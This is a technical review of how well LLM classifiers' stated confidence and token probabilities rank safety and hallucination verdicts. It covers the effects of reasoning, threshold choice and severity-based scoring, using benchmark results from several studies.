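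*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, a study from Amazon, measured how few distinct confidence values models use. Qwen3-32B labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and could state any confidence from 0 to 100. It used only eight values, and more than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95. An operator who rejected the least confident 23.6% of the verdicts got 97.9% accuracy on the rest. The next available threshold gave the 39.7% rejection rate already mentioned, so reaching 98% meant rejecting another 16% of the verdicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers also clustered on a few values, as did both models' answers with reasoning on.

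Bunching also distorts published comparisons. Researchers often plot accuracy against the share of rejected verdicts and join the points with straight lines. Between two thresholds, such a line shows results that the classifier can reach only by splitting tied verdicts at random. In the Amazon study, stated confidence scored 0.758 with straight lines and token probability scored 0.723, averaged over four datasets. With steps, which keep accuracy constant until the next real threshold, stated confidence fell to 0.713, below token probability, which stayed at 0.723. Agreement among four sampled answers fell from first to last among the five methods.

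*The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* found the same bunching across 25 combinations of model and dataset, none of them about safety. Stated confidence took between 1 and 13 distinct values per combination, with a median of 6. In the median combination, 58% of verdicts shared the most common value. The study also reports that stated confidence ranks cases surprisingly well, but its ranking measure seems to have the straight-line problem. On one dataset, GPT-5-nano gave every case the same confidence, which can't rank anything, yet it scored 0.811, while random scores would get about 0.62. A straight line would produce the same 0.811, which is the midpoint between 0.622 and 1.

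Asking for more decimals doesn't help. When the same researchers asked for three, the ranking score fell in all six combinations, in one case from 0.936 to 0.580. Losing the credit for ties may explain some of the drop, but 0.580 is below the level of random scores, so the extra digits added no usable information.

### What reasoning does to the score

When models were scored by token probabilities, reasoning lowered their recall at a 1% false-positive rate in every comparison that Chegini and colleagues averaged over their test sets, nine for safety and ten for hallucinations. The loss ranged from 1 to 26 points and was largest for a Llama-3-8B that they had trained on safety examples with written reasoning. At that false-positive rate, this model caught 40.0% of the harmful texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it, even though reasoning raised its accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6%.

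To see where the confidence came from, Chegini and colleagues stopped the reasoning after each token and read the probability of "unsafe". They gave Llama-3-8B a harmless prompt asking for a script for a 60-second video about making money with AI tools. The probability started at 9% and fell to about zero while the reasoning described a creative project. It began to climb after the word "However" and was 99% by the time the reasoning got to scams and get-rich-quick schemes. For the prompt "Hey, I have a query", the probability also rose from 0% to 99% once the reasoning had suggested that a harmful request might follow.

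The label's probability depends on the reasoning before it, so a mistaken argument can push it as high as a sound one. Some harmless texts then score as high as the worst harmful ones, and the threshold has to rise above their scores to keep the false-alarm rate fixed.

The average curves in the paper also climb towards certainty, but they cover only false alarms, which by definition end with the probability of "unsafe" above one half. Some climb was therefore certain to appear. Selecting only false alarms doesn't explain why the curves end near 1 rather than at 0.6.

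On some sets, picking the most certain flags was worse than picking flags at random. QwQ's label after reasoning caught 92.7% of the harmful HarmBench replies with 20.1% false positives, so acting on a random share of its flags would give 4.6% recall at the 1% false-positive limit. Picking the most certain flags by token probability gave 1.5%. The trained Llama had zero recall on HarmBench and XSTest after reasoning, so zero recall is not unique to stated confidence.

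Reasoning helped more with hallucinations, where the classifier may have to compare figures or follow several steps. The last column averages the scores from the two modes. All the recall figures use token probabilities because Chegini and colleagues report none for stated confidence on this task.

| Test set | Accuracy, no reasoning | Accuracy, reasoning | Recall at 1%, no reasoning | Recall at 1%, reasoning | Recall at 1%, averaged |
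|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CovidQA | 85.1 | 94.8 | 26.6 | 70.6 | 79.2 |
| DROP | 54.7 | 80.4 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| FinanceBench | 60.2 | 89.5 | 10.2 | 15.8 | 18.0 |
| HaluEval | 84.8 | 86.1 | 66.2 | 45.9 | 69.0 |
| PubMedQA | 89.6 | 83.7 | 54.0 | 23.6 | 55.0 |
| RAGTruth | 83.6 | 77.8 | 14.4 | 10.6 | 16.2 |
| Average, weighted by size | 81.4 | 85.8 | 51.8 | 39.2 | 58.0 |

On CovidQA, QwQ's plain verdict after reasoning flagged only 2.4% of the answers that their sources supported, so it needed little tightening to reach a 1% false-alarm rate. On DROP, whose questions require counting and arithmetic over a passage, reasoning raised accuracy by 26 points, but recall at a 1% false-alarm rate stayed near 7%.

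The effect of reasoning on recall depends on the false-positive limit. On the hallucination sets, QwQ's recall at a 3% limit was about 62% with or without reasoning, while at 15% it was 85% with reasoning and 77% without. On the safety sets, recall at a 5% limit was still much lower with reasoning (40%) than without it (59%). A service that blocks texts automatically might need the 1% limit, while one that uses the classifier to choose texts for a second check could accept 15% and keep reasoning on.

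### Telling the model to be certain

An easy alternative to a graded output is to write the threshold into the prompt. Chegini and colleagues instructed the model to output "unsafe" only if it was at least X% certain, with X between 60 and 99, then used the token probabilities to measure recall at a 1% false-alarm rate. When QwQ reasoned first, requiring 90% certainty raised its recall on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1%. The recall of K2-Think, another reasoning model, rose from 35.9% to 55.0%.

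The instruction must have changed how the models ranked the texts. The test resets the threshold to 1% false positives every time, so these figures would not have changed if the instruction had only made the models flag less. Perhaps a model that has to justify 90% certainty uses part of its reasoning to consider innocent readings of the text, though the experiment doesn't test this. Without reasoning, the instruction produced smaller gains or none, but recall was still higher overall than with reasoning.

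Making the model list reasons for both labels before choosing is a more direct way to get it to reconsider, but it worked less well. On Aegis, this raised Llama-3-8B's recall with reasoning only from 15.9% to about 21%, still below the 44.0% it had without reasoning.

Telling a classifier that gives only yes-or-no labels to flag a text when it is "at least 99% certain" of harm doesn't guarantee a false positive rate of about 1%. Even if every flag were exactly 99% likely to be right, the share of harmless texts flagged would still depend on how many flags there were and how common harm was. Chegini and colleagues don't report that share for each instruction, so we can't tell whether the 99% instruction produced a rate near 1%.

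### Averaging the two modes

Averaging the scores produced with and without reasoning recovered most of the recall that reasoning had lost. On the hallucination sets, QwQ's averaged scores reached 58.0% recall at 1% false positives, higher than either mode alone, and kept the accuracy of the reasoning mode. For a version of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, recall was 51.3% without reasoning, 35.0% with it, and 55.9% with the averaged scores.

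It is easy to see why this can work when the reasoned score is nearly always close to 0 or 1. Take three texts:

| Text | Score after reasoning | Score without reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

The reasoned verdict ranks A and B above C, and the direct score determines the order of A and B, which the reasoned score could not separate. Averaging therefore in effect takes only the verdict from the reasoning and the grade from the direct answer.

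On the safety sets, averaging changed the recall of five general-purpose models at a 1% false-alarm rate by between −3.1 and +1.3 points compared with no reasoning. Accuracy improved for four of the five, with the smallest model gaining the most, 12.7 points. Averaging requires running the model twice, once with written reasoning.

### A small classifier trained only on labels

If the grade comes from the direct answer, an operator may not need a reasoning model. To test this, Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained LeanGuard, a classifier with 395 million parameters. It reads the whole text in one pass and returns a probability of harm without generating any text. The training examples were the same 127,465 used for GuardReasoner, a guard model that reasons before each verdict, but Na removed the reasoning and kept only the labels.

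At the default threshold, LeanGuard and the version of GuardReasoner with about a billion parameters had similar average F1 scores, 82.9 and 82.05. At a 1% false-positive rate, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of the harm and GuardReasoner caught 10.1%. LeanGuard also needed about a hundredth of GuardReasoner's computation.

The two models differ in design, original training and reasoning, so the gap at 1% can't be attributed to reasoning alone. Na also ran a more controlled test, training the same Llama model with and without the written reasoning. The F1 was 81.35 with it and 81.42 without, but Na reports no recall at 1% for this pair. Apple's Llama, trained on the same dataset, provides some of the missing evidence. Its recall at 1% was 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without, close to Na's recall figures for the two different models.

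Na and the Apple researchers disagree about how much the model's judgment changes during reasoning. Na generated several chains of reasoning for each text, and a majority vote over them changed only 5% of the verdicts. A linear probe on the reasoning guard's activations also gave about the same confidence in harm, 0.67, early in the chain and at the verdict. Na concludes that the verdict is set before the model starts to write. The Apple curves, which cover only mistakes, show the probability changing a lot during reasoning. Both findings could hold if those curves describe a minority of texts, or if the probe detects a leaning that the label token doesn't yet reflect.

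*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), Na's follow-up on guards that also judge images, found that 99.8% of a reasoning guard's scores were at zero or one. At a 1% false-positive rate, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. Rounding could explain part of this. Na ran the models in a 16-bit number format that has no values between about 0.996 and 1, so storing probabilities in that format turns many different scores into ties. Operators can avoid these ties by computing the log-odds at higher precision and setting the threshold on those. This preserves whatever order the scores still have, but it doesn't help if the model gives its mistakes the same extreme scores as its correct answers.

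## Stated confidence as a detector of hallucinations

To turn stated confidence into a hallucination detector, a developer subtracts it from one. If a model gives an answer with confidence $c$, the risk of hallucination is

$$r = 1 - c$$

and the detector flags every answer whose risk is above a chosen threshold. The conversion is the same as for a "safe" verdict in moderation, because a model that gives an answer is in effect labelling it correct.

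Hallucination detection usually has a firmer standard of correctness than moderation, because a fact such as the Java Trench's location in the Indian Ocean doesn't depend on a policy. The model also often rates its own answer. This could make the rating more accurate if the model has some record of whether it recalled a fact or guessed, but a false belief that led to a wrong answer is also likely to lead to a high rating for that answer.

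Most users never ask for a confidence score and see only the model's wording, which is a poor detector of hallucinations. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in one missing a key detail, such as which chief was meant in a question about a chief's tribe. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on a third of the incomplete questions, and 52% of their answers to the rest were wrong. Across both versions, flagging every hedged answer would catch 25% of the wrong answers and also flag 11% of the right ones. But hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged ones, so a reader who has time to check only a few answers should start with the hedged ones.

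### Stated confidence beside other detectors

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 hallucination detectors on 17 datasets. The datasets cover 13 scenarios: six kinds of question answering, answers based on retrieved documents, summaries, mathematics, science, code, tool use by agents, and multilingual questions. Four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters wrote the answers, and GPT-4o-mini marked them against reference answers.

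The stated-confidence detector gives a model the question and the answer it wrote, and requires it to reply with a single number between 0 and 1. A program then subtracts that number from one. A similar detector, self-evaluation, asks the model to grade its answer as correct or incorrect and uses the probability of the grade instead of a written number.

Other detectors sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they vary. One of these measures is semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, so that "the Indian Ocean" and "it lies in the Indian Ocean" count as the same answer. With $p_k$ for the share of probability in group $k$, the score is

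$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

If five equally weighted samples all name the Indian Ocean, the entropy is 0. If one of the five names the Pacific, it is 0.50, and if all five differ, it is 1.61. SelfCheckGPT also samples answers and compares each sentence of the original answer with them. MIND uses the model's activations instead. In this benchmark, it was a small neural network that Li and colleagues trained on labelled answers.

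The table gives the AUROC for telling hallucinated answers from correct ones, averaged over the 17 datasets. (The averages are calculated from the scores for each scenario.)

| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Self-evaluation, token probability | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| SelfCheckGPT, text similarity | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
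| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| MIND, activations | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The first two rows give the most useful comparison because the same model judges the same answer in both. On all four models, reading the probability of a one-word grade was better than asking for a number, by 0.06 to 0.12. This agrees with the results from moderation, although the two prompts also differed in wording.

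Li and colleagues conclude that comparing sampled answers is generally more informative than stated confidence. Their results support this for the Llama models but not clearly for the Qwen models, where SelfCheckGPT did no better than stated confidence. Semantic entropy beat stated confidence only on the smallest model and was close to chance on mathematics with both Llama models, perhaps because long solutions are hard to group by meaning. MIND did best in the table, but it needs labelled answers and access to the model's activations. CCS also uses activations but averaged only 0.57 on the smallest model, so access to them isn't enough by itself.

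Stated confidence also detected hallucinations better on some tasks than on others. On answers based on retrieved documents, its AUROC was 0.60 to 0.68, and it beat self-evaluation on the two Qwen models. On summaries, its AUROC was only 0.51 to 0.56.

These figures may slightly overstate how well the weakest detectors work. No score in any scenario is below 0.5, though a detector with no signal should score below that about half the time. Li and colleagues may have reversed the results for detectors that ranked answers the wrong way.

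### When the program can't read a number

Small models don't always reply with just a number. When OpenHalDet can't find one in the reply, it assigns a confidence of 0.5. Most models state high confidence nearly all the time, so an answer at 0.5 ranks among the most suspicious. As a result, a correct answer with an unreadable rating is treated as riskier than a wrong answer rated 0.9.

A correction to another study shows how much missing ratings can affect the results. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, asked 33 models 1,500 multiple-choice exam questions and had them state a confidence from 0 to 100. When the program found no number in a reply, it entered 50, as it did for 980 of GPT-oss-120B's 1,500 replies. The first version of the paper reported an AUROC of 0.530 for this model and described it as a distinct kind of failure. After Cacioli removed these values, the AUROC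 was 0.800. The remaining 518 replies aren't a random sample, so 0.800 is uncertain too, but the near-chance result came from the values the program entered. Some of the low scores for stated confidence in OpenHalDet could have the same cause, depending on how many ratings its program failed to read.

### The same models under two formats

Cacioli's study also allows a rare comparison of a binary confidence question with a numerical one. Twenty of the 33 models had taken a separate 524-item test that asked them after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. Gemma 3 1B, 12B and 27B passed that test, but when they stated their confidence from 0 to 100 on the exam questions, their AUROCs were 0.498, 0.505 and 0.565, at or barely above chance.

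Three other models showed the opposite pattern. DeepSeek-R1 failed the keep-or-withdraw test because it withdrew 95% of its correct answers, yet its numerical confidence had an AUROC of 0.769. Gemini 3.1 Pro and a Qwen reasoning model kept nearly all their wrong answers, but they made too few errors for a clear result. Their numerical confidence had AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.745. Across all 20 models, the AUROCs from the two tests had a rank correlation of zero.

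The two tests used different questions, so they don't show that Gemma 3 can answer a yes-or-no question about its certainty but can't use a scale. The yes-or-no test is also fairly easy to pass. A model must withdraw more than 5% of its wrong answers and less than half of its right ones, and its choices must have some measurable link to its accuracy. A model that withdrew only 10% of its wrong answers and none of its right ones could pass, given enough errors to establish the pattern, even though its AUROC would be 0.55.

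The Gemma 3 models still failed the same criteria on the exam questions when Cacioli reduced their numeric confidence to two levels, counting 90 or more as "keep" and anything lower as "withdraw". The number of levels is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, and the wording of the request or the choice of questions probably matters too. To isolate the effect of format, a researcher would have to ask the same model both confidence questions about the same answers. Until then, an operator can't assume that a model that passes a test with "high" and "low" will also do well with numbers, or the reverse.

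### Frontier models and the effect of difficulty

Stated confidence can be much more informative in stronger models. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran their 200 questions three times on each of 15 models and compared the Brier scores with a guessing baseline of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, both with 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models scored worse than the baseline.

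That baseline is stricter than it looks, because random guesses are easy to rate when each has a 25% chance of being right. A constant confidence is a better baseline for testing whether a model's stated confidence adds information beyond its overall accuracy. If a model is right a share $a$ of the time and states $a$ for every answer, its Brier score is $a(1-a)$.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
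|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.1 is among the five models that did worse than the guessing baseline, but its stated confidence still scored better than a constant confidence level would have. Claude Sonnet 4's did not, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's was far worse. Flash-Lite's stated confidence was nearly always either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and its accuracy hardly rose with its confidence. Opus 4.6 used the whole range, and its answers were right more often at each higher level. The benchmark has a limited selection of questions, including some about facts that a model could not know, so the scores are more useful for comparing models than for estimating error rates in ordinary use.

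Stated confidence also responds too little to difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with LifeEval, in which a model is given a person's sex and minimum age. The model guesses the person's age at death and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The correct probability comes from US life tables, so the researchers could change the difficulty without changing the type of question.

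For the one-year range, the 11 models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, while the actual probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. The models were overconfident on the hardest version and underconfident on the easiest, a pattern that psychologists have also found in people. Across all six question sets in the study, average stated confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%.

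The stated numbers were too close together, but this does limited harm to a detector because their averages were in the right order, and an operator with labelled data can spread them out without changing the ranking. The differences between models were a bigger problem. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six. The stated confidence of Claude Haiku 3, an older model, averaged about 80% and hardly changed with difficulty, so rescaling could not help.

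LifeEval measures how well models judge an uncertain outcome, which is easier to reason about than whether a remembered fact is false. Another question set is closer to a safety classifier's task. Michael and colleagues gave the models ready-made answers, about half of them hallucinated, and asked how likely each was to be correct. The models were overconfident here too, so a detector that flagged only answers below a fixed confidence threshold would miss too many hallucinations.

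### Right and wrong answers to the same question

A more basic weakness of rating supplied answers is that models can give right and wrong answers nearly the same confidence. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang gave five open models a question with an answer already filled in and had them write only the probability that it was right. On average, the correct answer received 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer taken from another model. The two received the same confidence in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer received more in 22%. Counting each tie as half, the correct answer was rated higher in 55% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

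The models could reject an absurd answer, with average confidence falling to 0.183 when the supplied answer belonged to a different question. But their confidence also depended on details unrelated to truth. On trivia questions, they gave the usual form of a correct answer 0.114 more confidence than another accepted form. When a model had answered a question wrongly, it gave its own wrong answer about as much confidence as the correct one.

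Stated confidence did better on the models' own answers to many different questions, with an average AUROC of 0.702, probably because questions differ in difficulty. A model can rank its answers fairly well by giving low confidence on obscure questions and high confidence on familiar ones, even if it cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports a related result, that the components inside models that produce the stated number are largely insensitive to whether the answer is correct.

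When a chatbot rates its own answers to a varied stream of questions, its stated confidence can show which questions it is likely to get wrong. A classifier that checks another model's text has to judge a particular claim, and its stated confidence is a much weaker signal of whether that claim is true unless it can compare the claim with a source. All the models in the main experiment had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger models may be better at telling right answers from plausible wrong ones.

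Kim and Kang also found that the comparison between stated confidence and token probability depends on the text in front of the answer. They kept every answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only that text. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, while token probability had 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answer. When models answered multiple-choice questions with a letter, AUROC shifted by only 0.043 on average, and changing the text never changed which method scored higher. A safety classifier that writes "safe" or "unsafe" is closer to the multiple-choice case, so the finding casts less doubt on comparisons in moderation than in open question answering.

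### Hallucinations held with high certainty

Some false answers score high on every available measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reported that such errors can recur across different prompts, so random noise is an unlikely explanation. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) examined cases where the model had shown that it could give the right answer.

They first asked each question six times and kept those that a model got right every time. Then they changed the prompt, for example by adding an instruction to be accurate. The models then got about 4% to 14% of these questions wrong, depending on the model, dataset and prompt. One model had correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but placed it in the Pacific after being told to stick to the facts.

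The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by its lead over the next most likely token, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Between 9% and 43% of these wrong answers still fell on the certain side of the threshold. Methods that rely on certainty were much worse at catching these errors than at catching hallucinations in general. Performance dropped less for linear probes on the model's activations.

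Simhi and colleagues didn't ask for stated confidence, and they tested older open models. Their percentages also cover only errors on questions the model could answer, not all hallucinations. Still, stated confidence seems unlikely to catch an error that token probabilities and repeated sampling both miss. If a model gives the same false answer five times, its semantic entropy is zero, and asking how sure it is adds no new information about the world, while a search or a comparison with a source document does.

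### Where the grade still helps

Asking a model to rate its confidence in an answer takes only one short reply, while a sampling method needs several full answers. It also works on models whose providers hide token probabilities. An operator can send low-rated answers to a search tool or a person for checking, which finds errors faster than checking at random. But a rule that exempts high-rated answers from all checks will miss the errors the model rated with high confidence.

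How much stated confidence helps depends on the model and the subject. In Cacioli's data, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest AUROC, 0.806. Averaged over the 33 models, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.750 on professional subjects such as law and medicine, but 0.655 on formal reasoning and 0.662 on natural science. A single threshold for all subjects would therefore work less well for a question about physics than for one about accounting. These averages don't describe any particular model, because individual models' results by subject were too unstable to rely on.

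A newer model with a better AUROC also doesn't necessarily state much lower confidence in its wrong answers. Between Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, the AUROC rose from 0.565 to 0.771, mostly because the newer model correctly answered 83% of the questions that the older one had got wrong with confidence of 70 or more. On those it still got wrong, its confidence fell by less than three points. From Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5, confidence in the remaining errors fell by eight points, from 89 to 81. An operator who switched to the newer Gemma would have fewer hallucinations to find, but the remaining ones would be almost as hard to detect from stated confidence as before.

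## Certainty or severity: what the grade should measure

A classifier can be certain about what a text contains and still give an operator the wrong verdict, because platforms have different rules. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that X allows consensual adult content if the poster labels it, while some Reddit communities require posts suitable for a general audience. A classifier's 95% certainty that a post is sexual doesn't settle whether either site should remove it. Some developers therefore want the grade to measure severity instead, so that each platform can set its own cutoff on the same score.

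### Two texts and one number

Take two invented messages and a severity scale from 0 to 100. The first, posted in a game chat, is "You play like a drunk potato". A classifier can be sure that this is a mild insult, with a severity of, say, 30. The second, "I left something under the stage for them, wait until the lights go out", could be about a birthday surprise, with a severity of 0, or a bomb, with a severity of 100. Suppose the classifier puts the chance of a bomb at 30%.

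| | Insult | Stage message |
|---|---|---|
| Average severity | 30 | 30 |
| Chance that it breaks a strict rule (20 or more) | 100% | 30% |
| Chance that it breaks a loose rule (60 or more) | 0% | 30% |

The platform needs to know $P(S \ge t)$, where $S$ is severity and $t$ is the platform's cutoff. The insult is more likely than the stage message to be a violation on a strict platform, but less likely on a loose one. A single score gives both platforms the same ranking of the two messages, or a tie, so no formula for it can suit both. The messages should also be handled differently, because more facts could change the verdict on the stage message, while for the insult the platform only has to decide how much rudeness it tolerates.

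Google's *Safety settings* page makes a similar point with the sentences "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The punch might be more likely to count as unsafe, but a reader might find the slashing more severe. The filters it describes block text based on probability alone. The programming interface for the Google Cloud filters uses both probability and severity by default, but Google describes a rule that blocks a text if either score reaches the chosen level. Under that rule, using severity scores can block more texts, but a text that is certainly a violation is still blocked even if the violation is mild.

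Microsoft grades hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high, and the customer chooses the level at which filtering starts. This works well for the insult. For the stage message, the classifier has to return a single level, so the customer can't see that the candidates were "safe" and "high".

### Disagreement over the policy

Uncertainty about a verdict can also come from the people who write and apply the policy. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates three reasons why annotators disagree about safety labels. Some annotators misunderstand the task, for example by judging the user's prompt when they should judge only the reply. Some policies are ambiguous, such as a ban on "offensive language" that doesn't mention quotation for educational purposes. And some annotators hold different values.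 Better training helps with misunderstandings and clearer wording helps with ambiguity, but when values conflict, someone has to decide whose views should count.

A classifier that has learned from such labels might report 60% confidence in any of these cases. A severity score with a movable cutoff helps when people disagree about how much harm to tolerate. It does nothing for the stage message, where everyone agrees that bombs are bad and nobody knows what is under the stage. (Separate labels for missing evidence and unclear policy are another option, mainly for human review.)

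Platforms also differ in more than strictness. One may allow nudity and ban gambling, while another does the reverse, and no single cutoff on a shared scale can produce both policies. The alternative is to give the classifier the written policy. *CoPE* (2025) is a small content-labelling model trained on policies that contradict each other, so the same text needs different labels under different policies. A model can't do well on such data by relying on a general sense of what looks offensive. The training used only policies clear enough for raters to reach agreement of at least 0.9. *SafePyramid* (2026) tests whether a model can name every rule that a conversation breaks, using 3,000 policies with 61,699 distinct rules.

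Following a new policy is still hard for some classifiers. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), researchers trained image classifiers under one of five policies, from permissive to restrictive, and tested them under all five. They found that existing approaches did not carry over from one policy to another.

### Qwen3Guard's middle label

Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from the Qwen team, handles differences in policy with a third label, "controversial". *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines this label as covering content whose harmfulness depends on context or the application. The operator treats controversial texts as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

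The Qwen team had few examples of controversial texts, so they made the labels from disagreement between models. They split the training data in half and trained two models on each half, a permissive one with extra safe examples and a cautious one with extra unsafe examples. Each pair then labelled the other half, and the team labelled a text "controversial" if the two models disagreed.

The team calls the three labels severity levels, but this procedure finds texts near the line between safe and unsafe. The mild insult could fall near that line because it is barely a violation, and the stage message because it might be a grave one. Loose mode would then let both through.

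The middle label still helped when the mode suited the policy. The Qwen team trained a 4-billion-parameter version with and without it and measured F1:

| Test set | Without the label | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 81.3 |

Loose mode gained about ten points on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, where the annotators were permissive. Strict mode gained almost five on Aegis, where they were stricter. An operator who picked the wrong mode for Aegis would have lost 11 points compared with having no middle label. A movable threshold on the two-label model's token probabilities might have produced some of the same gains, so the test doesn't show that a third label is better.

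### Agreement as a stand-in for severity

*SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds a five-level scale in a similar way for conversations that include images. Three guard models judged each request and each response. The extreme levels, "safe core" and "unsafe core", require all three to agree, and the levels between them cover different patterns of disagreement. These patterns were grouped by how often texts that produced them were unsafe in two labelled datasets. The scale therefore roughly measures the probability of harm, though the paper presents it as a scale of risk severity.

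They also asked people which of two items was riskier. For items on neighbouring levels, people agreed with the scale 61.8% of the time, called a tie 22.4% of the time and chose the opposite order 15.8% of the time. For items at least two levels apart, they chose the opposite order only 5.8% of the time. On average, then, certainty is a usable substitute for severity, probably because extreme content is easy to recognise. But "riskier" can mean either more harmful or more likely to be harmful, so the check doesn't fully separate the two. An average is also a poor guide to texts like the stage message, where the possible harm is great but the evidence is thin.

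### FlexBench: one set of texts, three lines

Ding and colleagues tested the severity view more directly. Their benchmark, FlexBench, has 2,000 prompts and 2,000 chatbot replies, each with one of five severity tiers. A language model proposed the tier, human annotators checked and corrected it, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. The same texts then serve for three strictness settings:

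| Tier | Prompts | Replies | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 1,000 | 1,000 | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Low | 250 | 250 | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| Moderate | 250 | 250 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |
| High | 250 | 250 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Extreme | 250 | 250 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

The share of unsafe texts falls from 50% in the strict setting to 25% in the loose one, which lowers F1 even if the classifier separates safe from unsafe texts equally well in both. For example, a classifier that catches 80% of unsafe texts and flags 15% of safe ones has an F1 of 82 in the strict setting and 71 in the loose one. Ding and colleagues report that Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts fell by 19% from strict to loose, but some of that drop may come from the smaller share of unsafe texts.

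### How FlexGuard learns its score

FlexGuard is a guard model with 8 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning, a harm category and a risk score from 0 to 100. Existing training sets had only yes-or-no labels, so Ding and colleagues had a larger model, ByteDance's Doubao-1.6-Pro, score the texts using a detailed rubric. The rubric divides the scale into five equal tiers. In the violence category, for example, an angry remark with no plan belongs in the low tier, and a complete guide to an attack belongs in the extreme tier.

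They then adjusted each score to fit the yes-or-no label from the original dataset. Scores for texts labelled safe were squeezed into the range 0 to 40, and scores for texts labelled unsafe into 40 to 100. With $r'$ for the original score and $a$ and $b$ for the ends of the range, the new score is

$$r = a + \frac{r'}{100}(b-a)$$

A text with an original score of 45, in the moderate tier, moves to 18 (benign) if its label is safe and to 67 (high) if its label is unsafe. Ding and colleagues call this step calibration, but it doesn't compare confidence with accuracy. It also makes the score depend on the original datasets' policies, although the score is supposed to work for any policy.

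FlexGuard first learned to imitate these scores and the reasoning behind them. In a second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded it for choosing the right category and for getting close to the target score. The reward for the score is

$$2 - \frac{4\,|\hat{r}-r|}{\max(r,\,100-r)}$$

where $\hat{r}$ is FlexGuard's score and $r$ the target. If the target is 80, a score of 80 earns 2, a score of 60 earns 1 and a score of 0 earns −2. A near miss therefore costs less than a large error, whereas training on labels alone treats every wrong label alike.

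An operator can use the rubric's cutoffs of 20 for strict, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose. An operator with some labelled texts can instead try every cutoff from 0 to 100 and keep the one with the best F1.

Doubao and the human annotators agreed on 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of replies in a sample of 1,000 texts, and the adjustment raised these figures by about two points. This agreement is modest for a model whose scores are used as training targets. But the rank correlation between its scores and the human tiers was 0.83 for prompts and 0.81 for replies, so most disagreements were probably between neighbouring tiers. Confusing two neighbouring tiers changes the verdict in only one of the three settings, or in none if the tiers are high and extreme.

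### Results across the three settings

Ding and colleagues compared FlexGuard with general-purpose models that received instructions for each setting, and with guard models whose thresholds they tuned on a separate validation set. BingoGuard, one of the guards, also grades severity. The table gives the average F1 over the three settings and the F1 in the worst one:

| Classifier | Method of adapting | Prompts, average | Prompts, worst | Replies, average | Replies, worst |
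|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Written instructions | 73.26 | 70.95 | 77.43 | 74.07 |
| Doubao-1.8 | Written instructions | 77.26 | 73.80 | 76.13 | 73.53 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Tuned token probability | 75.10 | 67.06 | 76.61 | 69.16 |
| BingoGuard 8B | Tuned severity level | 74.22 | 68.31 | 76.59 | 74.80 |
| FlexGuard | Rubric's cutoffs | 80.29 | 76.63 | 78.69 | 75.81 |
| FlexGuard | Tuned cutoffs | 81.78 | 78.26 | 80.29 | 75.81 |

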